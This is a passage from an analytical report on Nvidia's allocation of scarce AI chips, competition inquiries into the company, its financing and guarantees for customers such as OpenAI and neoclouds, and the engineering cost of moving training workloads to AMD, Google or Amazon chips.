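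Nvidia may also want more customers than an auction would leave it with. The highest bidders would probably be the hyperscalers and the richest AI developers. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another, a price that Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium. An auction would make Nvidia more dependent on a few companies, several of which have their own chips. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is financing neoclouds to create a "multipolar world" of customers.

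These motives are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each matters. Apart from what Huang has said, they are inferred from Nvidia's behaviour. All of them would lead a self-interested company to give up some profit now for a stronger position later, so low prices are not evidence that Nvidia lacks market power.

### Smaller clouds pay more for networking

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same product for reasons other than cost. Nishball and colleagues found little of it in GPUs, which Nvidia sells at similar prices to hyperscalers, neoclouds, governments and other businesses. But Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer. Both could be right if hyperscalers get their discount on other parts of the system.

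Networking equipment is one such part. A training cluster needs switches to pass data between its servers, and SemiAnalysis's survey of GPU cloud companies found that one Nvidia switch, the SN5610, could cost a neocloud twice as much as a hyperscaler. In a comparison of two similar clusters, the neocloud spent 94% more than the hyperscaler on networking but only 10% more on capital costs overall. Those figures imply that networking makes up about 11% of the hyperscaler's capital costs.

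Hyperscalers get the lower price because they can credibly refuse Nvidia's offer, not because they buy more switches from it. Their engineers can design a network around cheaper equipment and work directly with the manufacturers. A neocloud without such engineers prefers a complete system that works on delivery. Part of the premium therefore pays for convenience, and a neocloud could avoid some of it by hiring those engineers.

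By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the premium matters much less than getting chips at all. Removing the whole premium from a neocloud's capital cost would let it charge at most about 45 cents an hour less for a Vera Rubin GPU and earn the same return. The place in the queue was worth $3.08 an hour in the scenario above, nearly seven times as much.

### How Nvidia chooses

Nvidia does not publish its allocation decisions. The table sorts the main claims about them by type of evidence. "Documented" means that Nvidia or its executives have described the practice on the record, though the company may not always follow it.

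| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Buyers need a firm order, and those with unfinished data centres may have to wait | Documented |
| Nvidia screens buyers for their plans and intended workloads | Reported, from remarks by its finance chief |
| Nvidia favours neoclouds when it divides up scarce chips | Reported; Huang denies it |
| Nvidia told some neoclouds to rent only to customers it approved | Reported; Nvidia disputes that it paused the programme |
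| Customers who also buy from rivals may have to wait longer | Reported as a fear; Nvidia says it allocates fairly |

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia fills purchase orders in the order it receives them. It starts by working out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres take a long time to build, and the customer must then place a purchase order. If a customer's data centre or some other component isn't ready, he said, Nvidia may serve someone else first.

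Even on this account, Nvidia has considerable discretion, because it helps shape the forecasts and judges whether a site is ready. The rule also differs from an earlier description, in which Nvidia did more than run a queue. Colette Kress told a conference in September 2023 that Nvidia looked at a customer's purchase order, plan, purpose and workload before supplying GPUs, according to an article reproduced by the blog Climateer Invest (2023). Nvidia may have dropped the practice since, or Huang may have simplified his description.

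Huang's version warrants some caution. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place but that they never begged and only had to place an order. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Huang an "unreliable narrator" in his commentary on the interview.

#### The favour shown to neoclouds

Patel told Huang in an interview that Nvidia was known for dividing scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they survived. Huang rejected the premise, but he also said in the interview that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist and Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are.

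Both statements can be true if the support came as money rather than as a better place in the queue. But the money also affects the queue, because a neocloud with Nvidia's investment or guarantee can place a firm order and finish its data centre sooner, and Huang says those are the things that count. A first-in, first-out rule is much less neutral when the vendor helps some customers order earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives an idea of how large this backing has become.

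Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether it favours neoclouds. Hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue has fallen slightly since mid-2025. That could mean Nvidia modestly favours smaller clouds, but it could equally mean that those clouds' orders are growing faster or that hyperscalers are using more of their own chips.

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, under which it promised to rent capacity that a cloud company couldn't fill and took a share of the company's revenue in return. Nvidia told some of these companies that they could rent only to customers it had approved, according to press reports summarised in The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). It also signalled that it would rather see the capacity spread among several smaller AI firms than go to one large buyer. Some cloud companies objected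 that they should choose their own customers, and some Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia denied this and said the business model was "still in place" and continuing to evolve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia's statement did not address the reported approval rule.

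If the reports are accurate, Nvidia was trying to influence which developers rent its chips, as well as which clouds buy them. A large training run needs many chips working closely together, so capacity divided among a dozen small firms might support a useful product at each but not the training of a frontier model. A preference for small customers could therefore widen access to AI computing while making it harder for a new developer to assemble a frontier cluster.

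Nvidia has also vetted customers because of export controls. In July 2026 it removed more than half of its Asian buyers from an approved list, according to the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide.

#### The fear of delay

After Huang spoke about the tension that allocation caused, Fortune (2024) reported that customers regard the supply of Nvidia's chips as a zero-sum game. Even a delay of a few months could put a developer behind its rivals, so a customer might avoid anything that could annoy Nvidia.

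In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that potential customers would deny having met Groq if Nvidia heard about it, because they were afraid their Nvidia orders would arrive late. As a competitor, Ross had an interest in the story, and he was describing customers' fear of delays rather than a shipment Nvidia had held back. He has since joined Nvidia as part of its deal with Groq.

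Nvidia's treatment of large customers suggests that it does not punish buyers for using other chips. OpenAI has agreed to buy AMD's chips and is designing its own, and Anthropic trains largely on Amazon's and Google's, yet Nvidia has invested in both. Huang told Patel that he was "not offended" when customers tried other chips. But these companies are too important for Nvidia to punish lightly, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would treat a small cloud company with one order in the queue. Fear of delays could also change what customers buy, even if Nvidia has never delayed an order on purpose.

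### Telling foreclosure from a queue

A company forecloses rivals when it uses its control over an essential input to deny them access to it or raise their costs. Nvidia could foreclose AMD by making customers wait longer for Nvidia's GPUs if they also bought AMD's. AMD would then lose sales it might have won on price or quality. Nvidia could also hold back GPUs from companies that compete with its own software, models or cloud services.

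In a shortage, Nvidia can carry out this kind of threat at almost no loss to itself, because someone else will buy every chip at the same price. A customer moved down the queue, however, loses a benefit that could be worth $27,000 per GPU each year. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia would lose a sale by turning a customer away. At a market-clearing price, the last buyer in line would lose little by missing out, because the chip would be worth little more to it than the price. Nvidia's low prices therefore increase its ability to punish disloyal customers, even though they look like the opposite of monopoly behaviour. This does not show that Nvidia has used that ability.

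The difficulty is that foreclosure and an ordinary queue produce the same complaint, a customer whose chips are late. To distinguish them, an investigator would need order and delivery records for many customers, and could fit an equation such as:

delay = a + b × rival share + c × order date + d × order size + e × site readiness

*Rival share* is the proportion of a customer's accelerators that come from vendors other than Nvidia, and *b* measures the extra wait associated with a higher share. If Nvidia ignores rival purchases when it allocates chips, *b* should be close to zero after controlling for the other factors in the equation. A clearly positive *b* would suggest that Nvidia penalises customers for buying elsewhere.

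Even then, a positive *b* would not be proof. A company experimenting with AMD's chips may have given Nvidia vaguer forecasts, and so have a lower place in the queue for an innocent reason. A better test would follow the same customers over time and check whether delivery dates slipped more for those that announced a deal with a rival than for similar customers that did not. Investigators would also want to know how often Nvidia classed a customer's site as unready when it had power and cooling. Contracts offering better supply in return for exclusivity, or internal messages linking a delay to a customer's dealings with AMD, would be stronger evidence than any statistical pattern.

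An authority would also have to show that the conduct harmed competition, which is hard to do in 2026. Nishball and colleagues point out that the same wafer and memory shortages that hold Nvidia back also limit the supply of TPUs and Trainium chips. If a rival can already sell every chip it makes, scaring away some of its customers won't reduce its sales this year. But the conduct could still discourage the long-term orders that a rival needs before it can reserve more capacity.

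Nvidia might do more harm to rivals through its suppliers than through its customers. Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more for its wafers. Nishball and colleagues believe he meant it, because Nvidia could afford the higher price more easily than its competitors could, though this is speculation about his motives. Buying scarce inputs to keep them from rivals would also be foreclosure, and it would be just as hard to distinguish from buying them out of need.

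Nobody outside Nvidia has the order and delivery records for such tests, apart from authorities that can compel the company to produce them.

### The competition inquiries

#### United States

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers the company's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials were concerned Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised customers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it won business on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them best.

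Two recent deals have widened the department's interest. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for about $20 billion and hired its top executives, including Ross, instead of buying the company. Officials are examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The concern is the loss of a possible competitor, which is different from the charge that Nvidia punishes its customers.

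In September 2026, Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. This review is running alongside the older investigation, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026).

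Semafor reported in mid-November that the antitrust investigation was still under way. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese outlet DoNews, there was no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang. Federal investigations into Megaspeed and Supermicro are separate from the antitrust case. After several years, the department has published no findings on whether Nvidia pressured its customers.

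#### France

French investigators raided a company "in the graphics cards sector" in September 2023 on suspicion of anticompetitive practices. The competition authority did not name the company, but the Wall Street Journal identified it as Nvidia, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia's French office raided*.

In the summer of 2024, the authority published a general study of competition in generative AI that listed the risk of abuse by chip suppliers as its first concern. The study mentioned the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, according to heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. It also listed restricting supply and discriminating between customers as possible abuses, but it did not find that Nvidia had committed any of these abuses.

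Press reports at the time, including one by BTW Media, said formal charges against Nvidia were expected, but none had followed two years later. In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the investigation was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. His staff then had to decide whether to close the case or issue a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges and lets the company reply. The authority has not made its specific allegations public, as PYMNTS notes, so outsiders can't tell whether they include chip allocation.

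In late October, Stan still described the French case as open. The subject has meanwhile gained international attention. In December, Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) announced a meeting of the G7 countries' competition authorities on the key inputs for AI.

#### European Union

Nvidia disclosed in 2023 that regulators in the European Union, China and France had sent it requests for information, BTW Media reports. Such requests are an early step and do not imply that a regulator has found anything wrong.

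The European Commission's most informative decision on Nvidia was its unconditional approval, in December 2024, of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among GPUs. The Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs worldwide, and it examined whether Nvidia could shut out Run:ai's competitors by making its GPUs work badly with their software. It concluded that Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to do so. This was a foreclosure inquiry in the strict sense, but it concerned software compatibility, and the Commission did not rule on how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. It is unclear whether the Commission's earlier questions to Nvidia have led any further.

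#### China

China's market regulator has gone further than the others, though on a different issue. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, the company behind much of Nvidia's networking business, on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying GPUs and networking equipment to Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and it could not force them to buy the two together. In December 2024 the regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's antimonopoly law.

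In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the law, and said it would keep investigating. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects. The regulator gave almost no detail and made the announcement during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, so many observers suspected a political motive. American export controls also prevented Nvidia from supplying some of the products that Chinese customers wanted, so the case is weak evidence of how Nvidia treats customers it is free to serve. It is unclear whether the regulator has since reached a final decision.

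## Why do chip vendors finance their own customers?

In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Many of these companies buy or rent its chips. Nvidia has also promised to rent capacity that some cloud companies can't sell, and to cover part of the rent on certain data centres if the tenants default. This support costs a vendor with a high gross margin less than it appears, because most of the money that returns as extra chip orders is profit. Customers get chips sooner than they could otherwise afford them, and Nvidia has used one guarantee to keep rival chips out of a very large site. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would now lose sales, lose money on its investments and owe guarantee payments at the same time.

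### How the arrangements work

The simplest arrangement is equity. The vendor buys new shares in a developer, which spends some of the money on chips or on renting them from a cloud company. The developer never has to repay the money. If demand falls, the vendor keeps what it earned on chips already sold, but its shares in the developer lose value along with those of the other shareholders.

A chip vendor can reward a customer for buying its chips by giving it warrants, which are rights to buy the vendor's shares at a fixed price. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, but AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, the highest being $600. The warrants come at the expense of AMD's existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. If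 OpenAI stops buying, AMD doesn't have to issue the remaining shares.

A guarantee to rent unsold capacity protects a cloud company and its lenders. In the arrangement described in Nvidia's filing for the July quarter, a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity. The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever someone else offers a better rate, and Nvidia may then receive a share of the revenue. Suppose the guaranteed rent is $3 an hour for each GPU. If the market rent is $4, the cloud company rents to others and Nvidia owes nothing. If the market rent falls to $1, Nvidia pays $3 for capacity worth $1, so it bears most of the loss.

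Nvidia also supports customers through leases. It has signed leases of about 15 years on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies, and it will owe the rent if nobody takes them over. In other cases the customer signs the lease and Nvidia promises to pay the landlord if the customer defaults. A customer can also lease chips from a financing company that buys them from Nvidia. Press reports in October 2025 described one such company, part-owned by Nvidia, that would rent chips to xAI for five years. If the customer stops paying, the financing company and its lenders are left with used chips, and Nvidia can lose any stake it holds in the company.

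Nvidia gives some large customers with good credit ratings up to a year to pay, which amounts to a short loan. Its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, according to the investor Tunguz.

### How much has Nvidia promised?

The table shows the maximum amounts in Nvidia's July filing, including a guarantee it signed in August.

| Commitment | Maximum |
|---|---|
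| Guarantees for OpenAI's planned site in Ohio | $105 billion |
| Agreements to rent AI cloud companies' capacity | $36 billion |
| Equity investments promised but not yet made | $25 billion |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | $3.5 billion |

The total is about $190 billion, though some of the promised equity is for companies that aren't customers. It excludes the shares Nvidia already owns, which Tunguz values at $101 billion.

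The Information's figure of more than $170 billion "on the line for neoclouds" comes from the same filing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the figure combines $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments with over $7 billion of direct investments in AI cloud companies. The $164.5 billion equals the table's total without the promised equity. Since $105 billion of those commitments supports a site for OpenAI, at most about $67 billion of The Information's figure is for neoclouds.

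By 25 October the ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees had risen to $118 billion, but Nvidia had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a figure of $540 billion for all commitments to suppliers and customers. Subtracting the $390 billion of supply commitments leaves $150 billion. The same subtraction for July leaves $143 billion, which includes no guarantees, so the $540 billion probably excludes them too. The total does seem to include data centres and cloud services that Nvidia rents for its own engineers.

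### From a $100 billion plan to a lease guarantee

Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed considerably since it was first announced. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent, which set out their plans but left the contract for later. According to Nvidia (2025), OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt came into use. The business site NeoFeed describes the plan as ten instalments of $10 billion.

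The companies never completed that deal. Colette Kress told investors in December that it was still a letter of intent, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, Jensen Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026).

Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), so Nvidia bought about 3.6% of the company. In return, OpenAI committed to using five gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, including two gigawatts for training, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia thus invested $6 billion per gigawatt, down from $10 billion in the original plan. Huang later said Nvidia was unlikely to invest in OpenAI again, according to TechFinitive's *OpenAI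 gets $110 billion funding injection and extends Amazon, Nvidia deals*.

Nvidia next provided a financing guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is leasing the site from the developer SB Energy, in which Nvidia has also invested $1.5 billion, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), but settled on a cap of $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

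The site has nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts with the lease it covers. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure should then shrink over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Kress said in November that the guarantees depend on financing, land, power and chip purchases being under way.

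According to Nvidia's filing, certain defaults by the tenant would trigger payments under the guarantee, but only for defined portions of the lease and power bills. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantee as backing the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent, but the filing is the better authority.

The cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia sold $30 billion to $40 billion of equipment for each gigawatt at a 75% margin, its gross profit would be $22.5 billion to $30 billion. The largest possible payout is therefore about equal to Nvidia's gross profit from filling the site with chips once, and a site with a 20-year lease would need several generations of chips. Nvidia would do worst if OpenAI defaulted after a lease began but before most of the chips arrived.

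### The other large deals

| Deal | Original terms | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Microsoft with Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, running on Nvidia chips | Part of both investments went into Anthropic's February 2026 funding round |
| AMD with OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrants for up to 160 million shares, for six gigawatts of chips | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. AMD gave Meta similar warrants in February 2026 |
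| Nvidia with CoreWeave, September 2025 | Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell until April 2032, under an initial order of $6.3 billion | Nvidia, already a shareholder, bought $2 billion more of its shares in January 2026 |
| Amazon with Anthropic, 2023 | Up to $4 billion | $8 billion promised by the end of 2024. $5 billion more in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow |
| Google with Anthropic, 2023 | Up to $2 billion | A stake of about 14% by early 2025. $10 billion more agreed in April 2026, with up to $30 billion to follow |

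The money Nvidia invests in Anthropic returns to Nvidia indirectly. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft keeps a margin and buys chips from Nvidia. Amazon and Google both design chips and own the data centres, so they keep more of each dollar Anthropic spends with them.

Amazon has done the same with OpenAI. It put $50 billion into the February round, and OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon thus invested about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly four times Nvidia's rate, but it also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute one of OpenAI's products.

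### What does a $10 billion investment cost the vendor?

Suppose a vendor with a 75% gross margin buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends all the money on the vendor's chips. The $10 billion returns to the vendor as revenue, and the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the vendor has spent a net $2.5 billion in cash, before tax, and owns $10 billion of shares. The developer gets the chips without using its own cash, in effect receiving a discount that it pays for in shares.

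If those shares are really worth $10 billion, the vendor has sold at full price and accepted an unusual form of payment. If they are worth $6 billion, it has given a $4 billion discount. It loses money on the whole exchange only if the shares are worth less than $2.5 billion, a fall of 75%.

In practice some of the money goes elsewhere, on buildings, electricity and cloud companies' margins. The general formula is:

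net cash cost = investment × (1 − share returning as extra orders × gross margin)

| What happens to the $10 billion | Net cash cost |
|---|---|
| All of it returns as extra orders, at a 75% margin | $2.5 billion |
| Two thirds returns as extra orders, at a 75% margin | $5.0 billion |
| All of it returns as extra orders, at AMD's 49% margin | $5.1 billion |
| The vendor would have sold the same chips anyway | $10 billion |

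The last row matters most in a shortage. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the investment adds no sales and costs the vendor the full sum. Nvidia said in August that supply would limit its growth the following year, which suggests the true cost of its investments is closer to $10 billion than to $2.5 billion.

However, there is some evidence against this. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had told his finance team that large cloud companies planned to use other chips, leaving Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. The two accounts may refer to different periods, because Nvidia's supply commitments run for several years. If Nvidia faces a surplus later, it would make much more sense for it to pay customers to take more chips.

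### A price cut for selected customers

A vendor can invest in just the few customers that are short of cash, whereas if it cut prices for them, other customers would soon ask for the same price. Investing also doesn't lower the vendor's reported gross margin. If a chip cost Nvidia $10 to make, cutting its price from $40 to $30 would lower the gross margin from 75% to 67%. Charging $40 and investing $10 in the buyer would keep the margin at 75%.

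Warrants are more visible because American accounting rules treat them as a discount, requiring a company to deduct from its revenue the value of warrants it gives a customer. At about $165, AMD's share price just before the OpenAI deal, 160 million shares would be worth $26 billion, or $4.4 billion per gigawatt. At $600, they would be worth $96 billion. The discount therefore costs AMD's shareholders the most when the share price has risen a lot.

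OpenAI's two gigawatts of Vera Rubin for training would provide about six million H100-equivalents, assuming about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, each rated at nearly nine times an H100. That is more than three times the capacity OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's $30 billion would cover only a tenth of the cost of the five gigawatts in the agreement, which would be $300 billion at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI and its cloud providers have to find the rest, and they might have built much of the capacity without Nvidia's money.

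The case that financing speeds up training is stronger for neoclouds, whose borrowing costs are high. Parekh explains that Nvidia's equity helps cover the part of a project that lenders won't finance, while its guarantees make the rest easier to borrow. Suppose a neocloud borrows $50,000 for each GPU and its equipment. If a guarantee cut the interest rate from 15% to 9%, it would save $3,000 a year, or about 34 cents per hour of continuous use. But as long as chip supply is the limit, a neocloud that can borrow more easily may only take chips another buyer would have had.

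### Keeping rival chips out

The Ohio agreement is the clearest evidence that Nvidia uses finance to keep out competitors. According to the filing, the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure in exchange for the guarantees, "subject to limited exceptions". To win the site, AMD would have to offer better chips and also replace a guarantee that Nvidia's much larger profits make possible. One exclusive site does not amount to market foreclosure, however, because OpenAI can use other chips elsewhere and has agreements with AMD and Amazon to do so.

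The equity investments seem to restrict customers less. In November 2025, Nvidia's management described its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to deepen technical ties and extend the reach of CUDA, according to Alpha Spread. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang defended them by stressing how important it is that all the leading models run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is openly trying to secure customers, but Anthropic has kept training on Amazon's and Google's chips, and large developers now seem able to take money from several competing vendors.

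Nvidia's high margin gives it an advantage in financing customers. As the table shows, AMD would give up about twice as much cash as Nvidia to make the same $10 billion investment, even if every dollar came back in extra orders. This may be one reason AMD pays with warrants. Nvidia can use the profits from its strong market position to defend that position without lowering prices for everyone.

### Is the demand circular?

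Critics call these deals circular because money leaves the vendor as an investment and returns as revenue. The sales are real in that customers receive working chips, but critics worry that customers may keep buying only while the vendor funds them, and that the vendor's rising sales then attract still more investment.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue its equity investments could have financed. In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. The true proportion must be lower, since some of the money went to companies that aren't customers, and customers spent some of the rest on other things. But the figure excludes sales that depended on guarantees or longer payment terms.

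Responding to critics in a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue and that its investments were small compared with its sales. This was reasonable at the time, since its equity investments in the first half of that financial year were only 1.4% of revenue. The figure is now 24%, which makes the second claim much weaker. Nvidia can still point out that much of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, which have large businesses of their own to pay for chips.

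Even the hyperscalers have made commitments that depend on future demand. According to Fortune (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun and were not on the largest cloud companies' balance sheets. Several of these companies also rely on OpenAI as a major customer.

The main danger is that the losses would come at the same time. If developers earned less than they expected, they would order fewer chips and rent less capacity. Nvidia's sales and the value of its shares in customers would fall, and more cloud companies would call on its guarantees. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, had a similar problem after committing about $8 billion to customer financing by 2000. When many of those customers failed, it lost both the loans and the orders. Nvidia is far more profitable, earning $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so even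 the full $118 billion of guarantees, spread over many years, would be unlikely to bankrupt it. The neoclouds and their lenders are more exposed. Parekh reports that yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October 2026, which suggests that investors saw a serious risk of default despite Nvidia's support.

Financial authorities have worried mostly about debt. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because the boom had not relied on borrowing. Two months later the Bank of England expected outside finance, mainly debt, to fund about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years. It warned that a fall in share prices could cause losses for lenders because of the growing links among AI companies and between them and credit markets. Nvidia's guarantees, which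 are meant to help customers borrow, have since strengthened those links.

Nvidia already seems more cautious. After the reported pause in some deals, Huang told neocloud executives in October to get their own customers to pay in advance, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Dina. The Journal expects Kress, who had doubts about some of Huang's deals, to cut back further. So far, Nvidia has only partly pulled back. In late October it was in talks to support the neocloud Firmus after its attempt to list its shares failed, Dina reported. If Nvidia withdraws, companies that can't borrow without its backing will probably have to delay their data centres or find customers willing to pay up front.

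## How hard is it to train on another vendor's chips?

In Ohio, Nvidia offered guarantees in return for a site that will use almost only Nvidia equipment, but most of its customers stay without such an agreement. A common explanation is lock-in, the cost of moving to other chips. For the largest developers, that cost is substantial but affordable, as Google and Anthropic have shown. These companies now buy so much computing that even a modest saving would pay for hundreds of engineers. A small developer would save less, so staying with Nvidia often makes more financial sense.

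### What ties a training run to Nvidia

Most AI researchers never write code for a particular chip. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source library that Meta created, using general instructions such as "multiply these two grids of numbers". PyTorch carries out each instruction by calling a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA.

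A fast kernel has to fit the hardware. To multiply two large matrices, it cuts them into tiles small enough for the chip's fastest memory and fetches the next tile while the chip multiplies the current one. The best tile size and order of steps depend on the chip. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to others. Its second version, which suited the older A100, reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. In 2024 Jay Shah and colleagues rewrote it around the H100's new features and reached up to 75%. Developers therefore have to redo some of this work even when they move from one Nvidia chip to a newer one.

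Nvidia also supplies libraries of finished kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying grids of numbers and cuDNN for other common operations. Another library, NCCL, moves results between chips. When thousands of GPUs each process a different part of the data, they must add up the changes they calculate for the weights before the next step, and a badly planned exchange leaves expensive chips idle.

A developer moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs also has to divide up the model differently, because the chips are wired together differently. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 450 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, compared with 50 gigabytes a second over the InfiniBand network between servers. Developers therefore place the parts of a model that exchange the most data on chips that share NVLink. A Vera Rubin rack puts 72 processors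 in one such group. Google wires each TPU directly to its neighbours in a grid of up to several thousand chips.

Engineers' experience with a chip is harder to transfer to another vendor's hardware than their code is. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Engineers who know Nvidia's diagnostic tools can often tell quickly whether a fault is in the chip or the software. A team new to another vendor's chips takes longer, and the cluster may sit idle while the team finds the cause.

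### What a developer has to rewrite

The table shows the main replacements for Nvidia's software.

| Task | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the model | PyTorch or JAX | PyTorch or JAX | Mainly JAX | PyTorch or JAX |
| Writing custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | Neuron Kernel Interface |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA | Neuron |

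Code written for Nvidia's chips needs the fewest changes to run on AMD's. AMD's software platform, ROCm, includes a language called HIP that copies most of CUDA's commands under new names, and a free tool converts much of the code automatically. Ordinary PyTorch programs often run with few edits. But a converted kernel may be slow, because AMD's accelerators run threads in groups of 64 rather than Nvidia's 32 and lay out memory differently. SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI300X for five months in 2024 and found so many software bugs that it could not train models with the publicly released version. AMD has improved its software since then, so this result is weak evidence about its current chips.

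Moving to TPUs usually means a different way of programming. Google's own teams use JAX, a Python library, with a compiler called XLA. PyTorch normally sends operations to a GPU one by one, whereas JAX gives XLA the whole training step. XLA then merges operations, plans memory use and adds the communication between chips. This saves the programmer a lot of work, but hand-written CUDA kernels don't run on TPUs. If the code XLA generates is too slow, someone has to write a new kernel in Pallas, JAX's kernel language. Data that keeps changing size also causes trouble, because XLA may have to recompile the program for every new size. PyTorch can run on TPUs too, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make it run better.

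Amazon's Neuron software accepts models written in PyTorch or JAX and compiles them for Trainium. Fewer developers use it, so a newcomer has less public code to copy.

Triton, an open-source kernel language from OpenAI, reduces the work of moving code between Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The programmer describes what should happen to one tile of data, and a compiler arranges the threads and memory for the chip being used. PyTorch can also generate Triton kernels automatically. But a kernel that gives correct results on both chips may run well on only one, and Triton does little to help a team moving to TPUs or Trainium.

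Once the code runs on the new chips, the developer has to check that it trains the same model. Different chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so their results do not match exactly. Engineers usually train small models on both systems and compare how training progresses. A small difference may be harmless rounding or a fault that will spoil a large run weeks later, and telling them apart takes skilled people and computing time.

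### When switching pays

A developer gains from switching when:

yearly chip spending × saving > yearly cost of porting and upkeep

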